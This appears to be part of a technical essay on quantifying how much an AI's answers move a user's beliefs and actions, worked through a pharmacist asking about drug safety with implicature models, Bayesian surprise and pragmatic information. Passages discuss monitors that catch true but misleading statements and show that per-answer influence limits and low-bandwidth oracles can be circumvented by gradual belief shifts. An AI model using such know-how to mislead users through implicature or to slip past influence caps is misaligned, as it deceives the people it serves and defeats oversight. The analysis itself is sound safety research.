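| Pragmatic listener | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The KL divergence from the prior is 0.58 bits for the literal listener and 0.77 bits for the pragmatic one, so the implicature adds 0.19 bits. Although this difference is small, the two readings can move the pharmacist's beliefs in opposite directions. If the AI says "some" when all the patients had side effects, its answer is true. A literal reading would raise the pharmacist's probability that all of them had side effects from 1/3 to 1/2, but the pragmatic reading lowers it to 1/4.

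The size of the implicature depends on α. At α = 4, the pragmatic listener gives "some but not all" a probability of 17/18, and the shift is 1.28 bits. As α grows, the shift approaches 1.58 bits, the same as if the AI had said "some but not all" outright. Scontras and colleagues explain that α usually has no direct interpretation and that researchers estimate it from data.

The result also depends on what else the speaker could have said. If "all" were not an option, "some" would carry no implicature. Scontras and colleagues report that researchers have no settled method for choosing the alternatives. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) uses a language model to generate them and has people rate how natural the model's interpretations are.

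In the basic model, the speaker's rule combines truth, informativeness and economy, which correspond to Grice's maxims of quality, quantity and manner. The rule has no counterpart to his maxim of relation, so it can't derive the reassurance in "Some patients have taken both without trouble". Extended models let the listener infer which question the speaker is addressing. For instance, if someone says a coffee cost "a million dollars", the listener concludes that the speaker is mainly expressing annoyance.

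Unger and Buschmeier object that the literal listener plays no useful part in Grice's reasoning. When someone declines supper by saying "I've eaten", the hearer has to work out that the speaker means supper this evening before the sentence can serve as a reason. If this is right, the 0.58 bits may not correspond to any stage in a real reader's thinking, although the figure still separates the effect of the implicature from that of the literal meaning.

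### Omissions, order and hedging

People can learn from what a speaker leaves out. Wilson and Sperber give the example of someone who says she has already written a third of her paper. Her audience can infer that she has written only a third, since she would otherwise have mentioned the rest. If an AI lists three side effects, a pharmacist may infer that there are no other serious ones.

This inference depends on how much the reader thinks the speaker knows. Suppose someone sees crumbs on John's plate but not the pizza box, and says John ate some of the pizza. The listener can't conclude that John left any. Scontras and colleagues describe an experiment by Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) that found people infer "not all" from "some" less often when the speaker has seen only part of the facts. A pharmacist who believes an AI has read the whole medical literature will therefore probably infer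 more from its omissions than one who thinks it has seen only a few abstracts.

Readers sometimes draw such inferences despite their background knowledge. In another experiment that Scontras and colleagues describe, people read that someone had thrown 15 marbles into a pool and that "some of the marbles sank". Marbles nearly always sink, yet participants inferred that some had floated. An expert might likewise let one word in an AI's answer override what she knows about a drug.

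Silence can also be informative. On Wilson and Sperber's account, a deliberate silence can convey that someone is unable or unwilling to answer, whereas Grice's theory allows only for inability. Safeguards that withhold risky answers, such as the guardrail that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose, can therefore still influence the user. Suppose the pharmacist thinks that the AI is four times as likely to withhold its answer when a pair is unsafe as when it is safe. If it declines to answer, her probability that the pair is unsafe rises from 1/16 to 4/19, or about 21%.

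Word order also affects what an answer conveys. Unger and Buschmeier compare "John ran to the edge of the cliff and jumped" with "John jumped and ran to the edge of the cliff". If "and" means only that both parts are true, the two sentences have the same literal content, but readers infer different sequences of events. An AI that reports "the patient took both drugs and had a seizure" suggests that the drugs may have caused the seizure, while "the patient had a seizure and took both drugs" does not. The choice of a single word can also add meaning. In "She is poor, but she is honest", an example from the University of Washington lecture notes *Grice*, "but" conveys a contrast that "and" would not.

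Hedges such as "might" and "probably" are harder to convert into bits because speakers use them differently. Scontras and colleagues report a study by Schuster and Degen (2020) in which listeners needed very little evidence to change their expectations about how a speaker used such words. If readers adapt to an AI in the same way, "probably safe" will reassure a new user less than it reassures someone who has noticed that the AI adds "probably" to everything.

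### Speakers without intentions

In Grice's theory, hearers infer what a speaker means, but it isn't clear that an AI means anything. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) argues that applying a theory like Grice's to language models introduces a bias if they are built to produce probable words rather than true statements. Other theories require less of the speaker. Davies (2000) argues that Grice's cooperative principle is about rationality, not cooperation in the everyday sense. Wilson and Sperber don't assume cooperation, since even a deceptive speaker wants the audience to think a message is worth their attention, but they still require an intention to inform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature* mentions that Saul and Green define implicature normatively. Under such a definition, an answer might implicate something that nobody intended.

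A reader can also justifiably draw such inferences without attributing intentions to the speaker. The pragmatic listener in the RSA model needs to know only how often the speaker gives each answer in each state. If an AI says "some" three times as often when some but not all patients had side effects as when all did, the pharmacist is right to arrive at 3/4, whether or not the AI meant to tell her anything. The word is then evidence in the same way as Scarantino and Piccinini's doorbell.

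Language models learn from human writing, so their choice of words probably follows human habits to some extent. An operator can override those habits, for instance by adding "consult a doctor" to every medical answer. The phrase is then no evidence about whether two particular drugs are safe together, but a reader who takes it as a specific warning may still withhold them. To measure an answer's influence, we need to know what readers infer from it, whether or not they are justified.

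### Can language models recognise implicature?

An automated monitor can catch true but misleading statements only if it recognises what they suggest. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition*, using 271 short texts. In one, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which suggests that they play golf near home. The researchers asked models whether the suggested claim was true and recruited 90 people to rate how likely such claims were.

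| Source of the implicature | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" suggesting "not all" | 100% | 100% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Implied causes in newspaper articles | 90% | 94% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Short artificial dialogues | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| Real telephone conversations | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

The perfect score on "some" may not show that models infer "not all" from the word. Two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, also judged every "some" item correctly when the researchers removed the sentence containing the word, so they may simply expect "not all" claims to be true. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier work for often testing only "some" and "all", and uses many pairs of weaker and stronger words.

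Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also added remarks that withdrew the suggestion, such as "Unfortunately the house is taking up time" after the remark about golf. In the telephone conversations, people both recognised the implicature and lowered their estimate after the added remark in 72% of cases, compared with 40% for the best model. GPT-5.4 almost always kept its view after an irrelevant remark, but responded correctly to only 32% of the remarks that should have weakened or strengthened that view.

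The comparison with people may be somewhat unfair to the models. A model had to assign the suggested claim a higher probability than its negation, while the human raters only had to rate the claim above their own average. Half of the items they rated included a withdrawal, which would have lowered that average.

Models also have trouble with context in other tests. Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, kept the wording of questions fixed and varied the situations in which people asked them. They conclude that models remain unreliable when the meaning depends on social and contextual cues. When models wrote their own situations, their interpretations sometimes went beyond what the situation supported. A monitor that over-interprets in this way might also object to harmless answers.

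Better instructions help models understand implied meaning to some extent. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) gave models a summary of Grice's theory or relevance theory before asking them what a speaker meant, which raised their scores by up to 9.6%. Just naming the theory raised larger models' scores by about 1–3%, so some of the models' errors probably come from how researchers phrase the task.

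## How far does an answer move beliefs?

Whether an answer states a conclusion or only implies it, it can influence a reader by changing what she believes. Bayesian surprise measures that change. It is the KL divergence between her beliefs after a message m and her beliefs before it:

S(m) = Σ P(ω|m) log₂ [P(ω|m)/P(ω)].

Here ω stands for each possibility she distinguishes, P(ω) is the probability she gave it before the message, and P(ω|m) is the probability she gives it afterwards. The pharmacist distinguishes two possibilities, that the pair of drugs is unsafe and that it is safe. The answer "unsafe" swaps their probabilities, from 1/16 and 15/16 to 15/16 and 1/16:

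S("unsafe") = 15/16 × log₂ 15 + 1/16 × log₂ (1/15) = 3.42 bits.

The answer "safe" makes her certain of something she already thought 15/16 likely:

S("safe") = log₂ (16/15) = 0.09 bits.

Neuroscientists' specific surprise has the same formula, so these figures match the earlier ones.

### Lindley's measure of an experiment

The idea comes from statistics. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) wanted to compare experiments by how much the experimenter learns from them. He derived his measure from Shannon's work and represented what the experimenter knows beforehand as a probability distribution, called a prior. He applied the measure to experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision.

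Lindley's measure is the mutual information between an experiment's result and the unknown quantity, and it has become the default criterion in Bayesian experimental design (Ginebra, 2007, *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*). If the pharmacist's question to the AI is treated as an experiment, its Lindley measure is 0.31 bits, which is the average surprise she expects from the answer.

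Ginebra treats the information in one observed result separately. He requires its measure to be zero when the result leaves beliefs unchanged and never to be negative. KL divergence meets both requirements, but DeWeese and Meister's specific information doesn't, because it can be negative. Ginebra objects to negative values because people learn something worthwhile when they discover they were too certain.

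He also suggests treating an unexpectedly large value as a sign that the prior most likely favoured the wrong possibilities, though the result may instead have been unusually informative or the statistical model may be wrong. The pharmacist could apply this test to herself, since the AI's actual answers average 1.76 bits of surprise, far above the 0.31 bits she expects.

### Television snow

Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, gave the quantity its present name and used it to resolve a puzzle that often troubles students of information theory. A television without a signal shows "snow", a pattern of random black and white pixels. Snow is boring to watch, yet it carries the most Shannon information, because nobody can predict one pixel from the others and an exact copy takes a huge number of bits.

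When snow first appears on a television, it is surprising in both senses. The viewer didn't expect it, and it changes her beliefs, since it may mean a storm or a toddler playing with the set. After a few seconds she expects more snow, and new frames no longer change her beliefs. Baldi concludes that the frames then carry megabytes of Shannon information but no surprise. Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues (2016), in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*, add that the two measures apply to different levels of description. The individual pixels remain unpredictable, but the viewer cares about whether the television is working, which she learned from the first frame.

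A message can also have high surprisal but low Bayesian surprise the first time it appears, as a meaningless error code would. *Novelty or Surprise?* discusses such a case, in which an observation is improbable under both of an observer's hypotheses. The paper describes Bayesian surprise as a reasonable use of the word "surprise" but expresses doubt that it is the only or best Bayesian account.

### The eye-tracking study

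Itti and Baldi (2005), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, tested whether people look at surprising things. They also proposed a unit, the "wow", which corresponds to doubling the probability of one hypothesis. With base-2 logarithms, a wow is the same size as a bit, so the answer "unsafe" gives the pharmacist 3.42 wows.

Eight people watched clips of crowded outdoor scenes, television broadcasts and video games while a camera tracked their right eyes. The 50 clips lasted a little over 25 minutes in total. The researchers analysed four people's eye movements for each clip, which gave them 10,192 saccades, the quick jumps the eye makes from one point to another.

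For every frame, a program computed six maps of the screen. Three showed static properties, such as the local entropy of the image, and the others showed motion, surprise and saliency, or how much a spot stood out from its surroundings. At the start of each saccade (a rapid eye movement), the researchers recorded each map's value where the eye was about to land and at a random point. The more the two sets of values differed, the better the map predicted where people looked.

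Surprise predicted gaze best, scoring nearly 20% higher than saliency, the next best measure, and 60% higher than entropy, the best static one. About 72% of saccades went to places with above-average surprise, and this rose to 84% for places that all four viewers chose. A later paper, *Of bits and wows* (Baldi and Itti, 2010), reports a score of 0.7 for surprise on a scale where chance is 0.5. A simpler measure of contrast scored 0.6, and one person's gaze predicted another's with a score of 0.8.

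The study is good evidence that people look where a simple learner would have most to learn, but it doesn't show how far anyone's beliefs moved. The program calculated surprise for simple models of small patches of the image, using 72 detectors for features such as colour and orientation, and Itti and Baldi say that it did not represent the viewers' own beliefs.

Bayesian surprise also doesn't always match people's sense of the unexpected. In *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences*, listeners rated how unpredictable sequences of sounds were. An approximation of Shannon surprisal predicted their ratings well, while Bayesian surprise did much worse, even though the two measures rose and fell together within most sequences. Another way of computing Bayesian surprise might do better, according to the paper.

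Some researchers avoid the problem by renaming the quantity. According to *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities*, they call the KL divergence "model updating" and keep "surprise" for Shannon's measure, and the two may correspond to different brain signals. "Updating" is probably the better name for influence, since an answer can change someone's mind without surprising them.

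### Which beliefs to count

The size of a belief change depends on which beliefs the measure includes. Weinberger's example is a slot machine that pays out with a fixed but unknown probability. Suppose a player initially considers every payout probability equally likely and has won half of her plays. She then wins once more.

| Effect of one more win, in bits | After 2 plays | After 100 plays |
|---|---|---|
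| Surprisal of the win | 1 | 1 |
| Change in her beliefs about the machine's payout probability | 0.16 | 0.007 |
| Change in her belief about whether the next play will win | 0.029 | 0.00007 |

The surprisal stays at 1 bit because she still expects to win half the time. Her beliefs about the machine change less and less as she learns. Baldi showed that in simple cases like this, the surprise shrinks roughly as 1/N after N observations. Her belief about the next play changes even less, because it depends only on her average estimate of the payout probability.

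The same choice arises in the pharmacy. An answer of "unsafe" may also lead the pharmacist to revise her opinion of the AI, of the manufacturer, or of other combinations that include one of the drugs. The 3.42 bits measure only the change in her belief about this pair. Including more beliefs can raise the total but never lower it, because the KL divergence over a finer set of possibilities is at least as large as over a coarser one.

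Readers also differ in the distinctions they draw. Zarcone and colleagues give the example of a viewer who turns on the television and finds either CNN or the BBC. If she knows no English and thinks of both as channels she can't understand, which one appears makes little difference to her beliefs.

### Why the order matters

KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions, and researchers have used both orders to measure surprise. In a 2002 paper, Baldi put the earlier beliefs first and thought the order rarely mattered. Itti and Baldi later put the new beliefs first, as the formula at the start of this section does.

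For the answer "unsafe", the order makes no difference. The two distributions are mirror images, so both orders give 3.42 bits. For "safe", it makes all the difference:

| Pharmacist's belief that the pair is unsafe, after "safe" | New beliefs first | Old beliefs first |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.09 bits | 0.91 bits |
| One in a trillion | 0.09 bits | 2.15 bits |
| Zero | 0.09 bits | Infinite |

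With the old beliefs first, the formula averages over what she used to believe. She used to give "unsafe" a probability of 1/16, so if she now gives it zero, the result is infinite. If she still has some doubt, the result depends heavily on whether that doubt is one in a million or one in a trillion, which would make no practical difference to a pharmacist.

Weinberger prefers to put the new beliefs first because he assumes, "perhaps naively", that they improve on the old ones. This order also gives the surprise a concrete meaning. Suppose the shortest possible binary code for reporting whether pairs are safe is designed using the pharmacist's old beliefs as the probabilities. If her new beliefs are right, the surprise is the average number of extra binary digits this code uses compared with one based on the new beliefs, apart from rounding to whole digits.

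This order also limits surprise. Weinberger shows that it can't exceed −log₂ q, where q is the smallest probability the receiver gave to any possibility beforehand. For the pharmacist, the limit is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. For someone who gave the danger a 1 in 1,000 chance, surprise could reach almost 10 bits.

### Surprise and surprisal

A reader who updates by Bayes's rule can't be moved by more bits than the surprisal of the message under her own expectations. The proof takes two lines:

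S(m) = Σ P(ω|m) log₂ [P(ω|m)/P(ω)] = Σ P(ω|m) log₂ [P(m|ω)/P(m)]

≤ Σ P(ω|m) log₂ [1/P(m)] = −log₂ P(m).

The first line follows from Bayes's rule, which makes the two ratios equal. The second holds because P(m|ω), the probability of the message if ω is the case, is at most 1.

For the answer "unsafe", the surprise is 3.42 bits and the surprisal under the pharmacist's expectations is 3.91 bits. The difference of 0.49 bits comes from false alarms. She expects the AI to call one safe pair in 225 "unsafe", so the word would still be surprising if she knew that the pair was safe. After hearing the answer, she thinks there is a 1/16 chance that it is a false alarm, and 1/16 × log₂ 225 is 0.49 bits.

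The two quantities are equal when the message was certain under every possibility that remains open. Zarcone and colleagues describe such a case in reading, where the surprisal of a word equals the KL divergence between a reader's probabilities for whole utterances after and before she meets the word. A whole utterance includes all its words, so the word was certain under every utterance that remains possible.

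The inequality holds only if P(m) is the reader's own probability for the message. The AI actually answers "unsafe" half the time, which gives that answer a surprisal of 1 bit, but it moves the pharmacist's beliefs by 3.42 bits. Surprisal calculated from the AI's output frequencies is therefore not an upper bound on how far its answers move her beliefs.

The limit also holds only if the reader follows Bayes's rule. Suppose the pharmacist expects occasional false alarms but forgets about them when she sees a warning, and becomes certain that the pair is unsafe. Her belief moves by 4 bits, more than the warning's surprisal of 3.91 bits under her own expectations. People who trust an AI more than they would on reflection could exceed the limit in the same way.

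### Belief changes and decisions

So far the pharmacist has withheld drugs with a probability equal to her belief that they are unsafe. Suppose she instead follows a more realistic rule and withholds any pair with a risk above 5%.

| Her belief that the pair is unsafe | Surprise | Decision before | Decision after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 4% to 6% | 0.0065 bits | Hand over | Withhold |
| From 1/16 to 15/16 ("unsafe") | 3.42 bits | Withhold | Withhold |
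| From 1/16 to 0 ("safe") | 0.09 bits | Withhold | Hand over |

The move from 4% to 6% is more than 500 times smaller than the move from 1/16 to 15/16, but only the smaller move changes what the patient receives. Since 1/16 is already above 5%, she would have withheld the drugs even without the warning. Under this rule, "safe" is the more influential of the AI's two answers, although it hardly changes her beliefs.

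Decision theorists have a measure that takes the decision into account. Ginebra describes it as the loss a person expects to avoid, judged by her new beliefs, by choosing what now seems best instead of what seemed best before. A 5% threshold makes sense if handing over an unsafe pair is 19 times as bad as withholding a safe one. If withholding a safe pair counts as a loss of 1, the move from 4% to 6% avoids a loss of 0.2, because handing over the drugs now has an expected loss of 0.06 × 19 = 1.14 and withholding them has one of 0.94. The answer "unsafe" avoids no loss, and "safe" avoids a loss of 1.

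This measure would miss some effects that matter later. The pharmacist would have withheld the pair today anyway, but after reading "unsafe" she might warn a colleague or refuse the same pair to the next patient. Such cases help explain Lindley's interest in knowledge for its own sake, since nobody knows in advance which decisions a belief will affect.

Small changes can also add up to a large one without much total surprise. Suppose ten answers move the pharmacist from 1/16 to 15/16, each multiplying the odds of danger by about 1.72. Their surprises total only 0.34 bits, a tenth of the figure for a single jump, and none exceeds 0.06 bits. With 100 equal steps, the total would be 0.034 bits. A limit on the surprise of each answer, or even on the sum over many answers, could therefore permit a complete reversal of belief if it happened gradually. Comparing her final beliefs with her initial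 ones would give the full 3.42 bits.

### Finding out what people believe

To compute any of these figures for a real pharmacist, a researcher needs her probabilities before and after the answer. The obvious method is to ask her for a percentage both times. Paying her by a logarithmic scoring rule can encourage careful replies. Her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever turns out to be true, so she gets the highest expected score by reporting exactly what she believes.

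Under this rule, Bayesian surprise is also the number of points a person expects to gain by updating her report. After the pharmacist reads "unsafe", she expects to score 3.42 points more with her new report than with her old one. But a wrong report of 0% leads to an infinite loss, so researchers have to exclude 0% and 100% or use a rule with finite losses.

Extreme and rounded replies distort measured surprise even without payments. If she says 0% before the answer and 10% afterwards, her measured surprise is infinite, although she may only have meant that the risk was too small to worry about. If she rounds both 4% and 6% to 5%, it is zero, and the researcher misses a change that reversed her decision. It therefore makes sense to ask her what she would do as well as what she believes.

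Asking people for their estimate beforehand can change the result. A pharmacist who has just put a number on the risk may think harder about the AI's answer, or stick to her number to seem consistent. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning people to two groups, only one of which sees the answer, and asking each person once. The difference between the groups estimates the average effect of the answer, but changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If half the readers go from 50% to 90% and the other half from 50% to 10%, the average stays at 50% even though every reader has moved by 0.53 bits.

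Researchers may also need to measure each wording of an answer separately. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, the 2025 user study, found that beliefs shifted with an answer's detail and confidence. "Definitely unsafe, because both drugs thin the blood" might therefore shift the pharmacist's belief more than "unsafe" alone.

Converting such shifts into bits requires probabilities, and a rating of how strongly someone believes a claim may not be one. A move from 6 to 7 on a seven-point scale could represent a change from 80% to 90% (0.05 bits) or from 80% to 99% (0.26 bits). Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues compared each rating with the person's own average, which is a reasonable way to tell whether someone accepted a suggestion but doesn't give the absolute probabilities required to calculate Bayesian surprise.

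## How far does an answer change actions?

A message can fail to change what a person does because she already knows what it says or because she can't make sense of it. In 1972, Ernst Ulrich and Christine von Weizsäcker built the concept of pragmatic information around this observation. According to *Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal* (beim Graben, 2024), they set three requirements for measuring it. The measure should reflect a message's impact on the receiver's state of mind. It should be zero for both pure confirmation and pure novelty. It should also treat novelty and confirmation as incompatible, somewhat like the pairs of quantities in quantum physics that can't both have exact values.

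The second requirement has had the most influence. If a pharmacist has just read in a handbook that two drugs are safe together, an AI's answer of "safe" only confirms what she knows. A warning in a language she can't read is new but gives her nothing to act on. Pragmatic information lies between these extremes, in messages that are both new and intelligible to her.

### Novelty and confirmation

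The simplest way to get a zero at both ends is to multiply a measure of novelty by a measure of confirmation, as Kornwachs and von Lucadou suggested in 1982. If a message's surprisal represents its novelty and its probability p represents confirmation, the product is −p log₂ p, which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and peaks at 0.53 bits when p is about 0.37. The pharmacist expects the AI to say "unsafe" once in 15 questions, so that answer scores 3.91 × 1/15, or 0.26 bits. But a meaningless error code that she expected equally often would score the same, because the formula depends only on the message's probability, not its effect.

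In beim Graben's own version, a message is an operation that turns the receiver's earlier beliefs into later ones, and its pragmatic information is the KL divergence between the two, the same formula as Bayesian surprise. The measure is zero for confirmation because a message that follows from what the receiver already believes doesn't change her beliefs. It is also zero for novelty if she can't process the message and so ignores it. Beim Graben meets the third requirement by pointing out that the order of messages can matter. "The patient takes warfarin. It thins the blood" makes sense, but in the reverse order "it" has nothing to refer to.

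The zero for novelty comes from an assumption about the receiver, not from the formula. The divergence rises as a message departs further from what she believed, then drops to zero when she stops understanding it, at a point the formula doesn't determine. But a careful pharmacist who can't read a warning might still hold back the drugs and phone a colleague. A limit on influence should count this as an effect, even though the Weizsäckers' requirement suggests a value of zero.

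To test his measure, beim Graben used a study by Cheung and colleagues (2019) in which 39 adults rated the pleasantness of 1,039 chords in 30 progressions, taken from pop songs and stripped of melody and rhythm. Listeners enjoyed surprising chords when they had felt sure of what was coming, and unsurprising chords when they had felt unsure. KL divergence showed a broadly similar pattern, but only after beim Graben set aside half of the solutions to his equation.

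Each level of uncertainty fits two starting beliefs, since someone is equally uncertain at 1/16 and at 15/16. Beim Graben rejected half of these solutions, including the pharmacist's, because they violate the second requirement. In his scheme, her uncertainty before the answer "unsafe" is 0.34 bits. Afterwards she gives danger a probability of 15/16, so the surprise is 0.09 bits. Both figures are low, which means that the message counts as banal. That would be right if she had started at 15/16, because the answer would have changed nothing. But she started at 1/16, and the answer moved her belief by 3.42 bits. Rejecting such cases may be reasonable in a theory of musical pleasure, but a theory of influence has to include messages that overturn confident beliefs.

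Dieter Gernert gave the example of a cash register in his historical overview for *Pragmatic Information*, a 2006 special issue of the journal *Mind and Matter*. At closing time, a shopkeeper wants to know the day's total, not the list of sales. By adding up the list, the register produces pragmatic information, because the total is closer to what she needs. The total follows from the list, so Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory would assign it no information beyond the list.

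Weinberger explains the example in terms of beliefs. Suppose the shopkeeper skims the list and thinks a profit and a loss for the day are equally likely. If she trusts the total, it settles the question and changes her beliefs by 1 bit. If she thinks the register's software is faulty and relies on her own addition instead, the total's pragmatic information is zero.

### Weinberger's first definition

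Weinberger approached the subject as an engineer who had worked on software for the Space Shuttle. The Shuttle's guidance system chose the desired course, its navigation system estimated the actual course, and its flight control system moved the rudder and flaps to correct the difference. In his 2002 paper, which applies pragmatic information to a model of evolution, Weinberger treats the guidance and navigation systems as senders of messages and the flight control system as a decision maker. A decision maker can also be an animal, a person or a group.

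Without a message, the decision maker selects option i with probability qᵢ. With message m, the probability is p(i|m). Weinberger uses probabilities because the decision maker may not know which outcome is best, may use its information poorly, or may fail to carry out what it decided. If message m comes with probability φ(m), the pragmatic information of the whole message ensemble is

I = Σ φ(m) Σ p(i|m) log₂ [p(i|m)/qᵢ].

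The inner sum is the KL divergence for one message, and the outer sum averages it over the messages. The pharmacist can withhold the drugs or hand them over. If she withholds them with a probability equal to her belief that they are unsafe, her actions change by the same amount as her beliefs, by 3.42 bits for the message "unsafe" and by 0.09 bits for "safe".

The 2002 paper is not entirely clear about what the options are. Weinberger sometimes describes the probabilities as those of the receiver's actions and sometimes as those of the outcomes. The same action can lead to different outcomes. For instance, if the pharmacist withholds the drugs, the patient may still buy them elsewhere.

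### Is the formula unique?

Weinberger proved that, apart from the choice of unit, his formula is the only continuous one with three properties:

1. If a message narrows N equally likely outcomes to P equally likely ones, the amount of information depends only on P/N and always changes in the same direction as P/N grows.
2. The amounts add up for messages that don't affect how the receiver uses each other.
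3. If the outcomes fall into groups, the amount is a weighted average of what it would take to make each group certain, minus the uncertainty that remains about the group.

The first two properties lead to a logarithm. Suppose one message narrows the possible doses for a patient from eight to two, and another does the same for a second patient. Each message reduces the possibilities by a factor of 4, and together they reduce 64 combinations to four, a factor of 16. The amount of information for a factor of 16 must therefore be twice the amount for a factor of 4, as it is with a logarithm. With base 2, each message carries 2 bits and the pair carries 4.

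The third property handles messages that leave some doubt. Suppose the pharmacist would withhold the drugs in one of 16 equally likely cases and hand them over in the other 15. Making "withhold" certain would take log₂ 16, or 4 bits, and making "hand over" certain would take log₂ (16/15), or 0.09 bits. The answer "unsafe" raises the probability of withholding to 15/16 and lowers that of handing over to 1/16, so the weighted average is 3.76 bits. This is too high, because she isn't certain to do either. Subtracting the remaining uncertainty of 0.34 bits leaves 3.42 bits.

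The third property already contains Shannon's entropy, so the theorem proves less than it seems to. People who don't want that property can measure a change in conduct differently, for example by subtracting the old probability of withholding from the new one, which gives 15/16 − 1/16, or 7/8. Such differences have the first property but not the second, since they don't add up over independent decisions. Whether they should add up depends on what the measure is for.

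### From actions to the state of the world

Weinberger later changed what the probabilities describe. In the revised theory, last updated in August 2026, Weinberger applies the same formula to ω, the state of the world that informs the decision. For the pharmacist, ω is whether the pair is unsafe. The pragmatic information of a single message is then its Bayesian surprise about ω.

With this change, a researcher can calculate the measure without knowing which actions are open to the pharmacist or how she chooses between them. The measure also works for people who follow firm rules. If the pharmacist withholds every pair with a risk above 5%, and the answer "safe" makes her hand over a pair she would otherwise have withheld, the probability of that action rises from zero to one and the 2002 formula gives an infinite result. Her belief about the pair changes by only 0.09 bits.

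The drawback is that the measure no longer tracks conduct. To get finite numbers for her actions, suppose she mistakenly does the opposite of what her rule requires once in every 100 decisions.

| Answer | Change in her belief about the pair | Change in her action |
|---|---|---|
| "unsafe" | 3.42 bits | 0 bits |
| "safe" | 0.09 bits | 6.50 bits |

The two versions of the theory rank the answers in opposite orders. Without an answer, she withholds the pair with a probability of 99%. The answer "safe" lowers that probability to 1%, while "unsafe" doesn't change it. The second column of figures is the relevant one for measuring how far the AI changes what happens to patients.

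Weinberger seems to have kept part of the older idea. He still wants two messages to have equal pragmatic information if they always lead to the same decision probabilities, however much their content differs. Under the 5% rule, "unsafe" and "the risk is 8%" both lead the pharmacist to withhold the drugs, but accepting the 8% figure moves her belief by only 0.0035 bits, about a thousandth as much as "unsafe" does. He could keep such messages equal by letting ω be the decision itself, which would restore the 2002 definition.

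### The slot machine again

Weinberger uses a slot machine example to show how pragmatic information differs from entropy. Each play costs $1 and pays $2 with a fixed but unknown probability, and ω denotes whether the next play will pay. By Laplace's rule, the player's estimate of the probability of a payout after w wins in T plays is (w + 1)/(T + 2).

Each new result changes this estimate less than the one before, but every result has the same entropy. If the machine pays half the time, a record of 1,000 plays has an entropy of 1,000 bits. Most of that entropy comes from which plays won, but the player only needs to know how many did. Weinberger's graph of pragmatic information assumes that the number of wins stays at its most likely value, here half the plays. On that assumption, the total pragmatic information of all 1,000 results is about 0.29 bits.

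Later results can affect what the player does as much as early ones. After one win in two plays, her estimate is 1/2, which is break-even. Another win raises it to 3/5, so she should keep playing, and a loss lowers it to 2/5, so she should stop. After 50 wins in 100 plays she is back at break-even, and the next result again decides whether she plays, even though the change in her belief is more than 400 times smaller than after two plays. The amount of money involved is smaller too. The early win leads her to expect a profit of 20 cents per play, and the later one a profit of about 1 cent.

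Weinberger also notes that each result carries more pragmatic information when the payout probability is close to 1/2, because the decision is less obvious there. That is true for this machine, since 1/2 is its break-even point. But the formula doesn't include prices. If a win paid $10, the hard decisions would be about machines that pay out about one time in ten, and the formula would still give higher values near 1/2.

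The calculation also assumes the player remembers every play. Weinberger says it would look quite different if the player remembered only the last five. Suppose two of those five were wins, so that her estimate is 3/7. If she now wins and forgets an earlier loss, the estimate rises to 4/7, a change of 0.06 bits. A change of this size can happen however long she has been playing, so the pragmatic information of new results doesn't shrink to zero.

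### The lost ceiling

The most important correction in the revised theory is to Weinberger's 2002 claim that the pragmatic information of a message ensemble never exceeds its entropy. This claim would have been very useful for AI safety if it were true. A low-bandwidth oracle with two possible answers has an entropy of at most 1 bit per answer, so the average influence of its answers could not have exceeded 1 bit either.

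Weinberger first equated pragmatic information with the mutual information between the messages and the outcomes, then used the fact that mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the messages. The second step is correct, but the first holds only if the receiver's starting beliefs equal the average of her later ones, and the pharmacist's don't. Weinberger repeated the ceiling in *Pragmatic Information and Gaian Development*, his article in the 2006 special issue. In the revised theory he calls the 2002 version a confusion and gives the general result.

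To derive it, let pᵢ be the average probability of state i over all the messages that come. The ratio in the formula then splits into two factors:

p(i|m)/qᵢ = [p(i|m)/pᵢ] × [pᵢ/qᵢ].

The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Averaging the first part over states and messages gives the mutual information between the messages M and the states Ω. Averaging the second gives the KL divergence of the average beliefs p from the baseline q:

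pragmatic information = I(M;Ω) + D(p‖q).

The second term is never negative, so pragmatic information is at least as large as mutual information. The earlier upper bound holds only when D(p‖q) is zero.

For the pharmacist, both terms are easy to calculate. She starts at 1/16, and the AI gives each answer half the time. "Unsafe" takes her to 15/16 and "safe" takes her to 0, so her average belief after an answer is 15/32. The mutual information is the entropy of this average belief minus the uncertainty that remains after each answer:

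I(M;Ω) = H(15/32) − ½ H(15/16) − ½ H(0) = 0.997 − 0.169 − 0 = 0.83 bits.

The baseline term compares 15/32 with the 1/16 she started from:

D(p‖q) = 15/32 × log₂ (15/2) + 17/32 × log₂ (17/30) = 1.363 − 0.435 = 0.93 bits.

The total is 0.83 + 0.93 = 1.76 bits per answer, which is also the average of 3.42 and 0.09. The answers have an entropy of only 1 bit.

The result depends heavily on how often the AI gives each answer, even if the pharmacist's reaction to each one stays the same.

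| How often the AI says "unsafe" | Entropy of its answers | Mutual information | Baseline term | Pragmatic information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 15 questions, as she expects | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Half the time | 1 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 1.76 |
| Always | 0 | 0 | 3.42 | 3.42 |

In the last row, the answers have zero entropy, yet each moves her by 3.42 bits. The only remaining limit depends on her starting beliefs, and for her it is 4 bits per answer. An oracle's designers can't lower this limit by shortening the list of answers.

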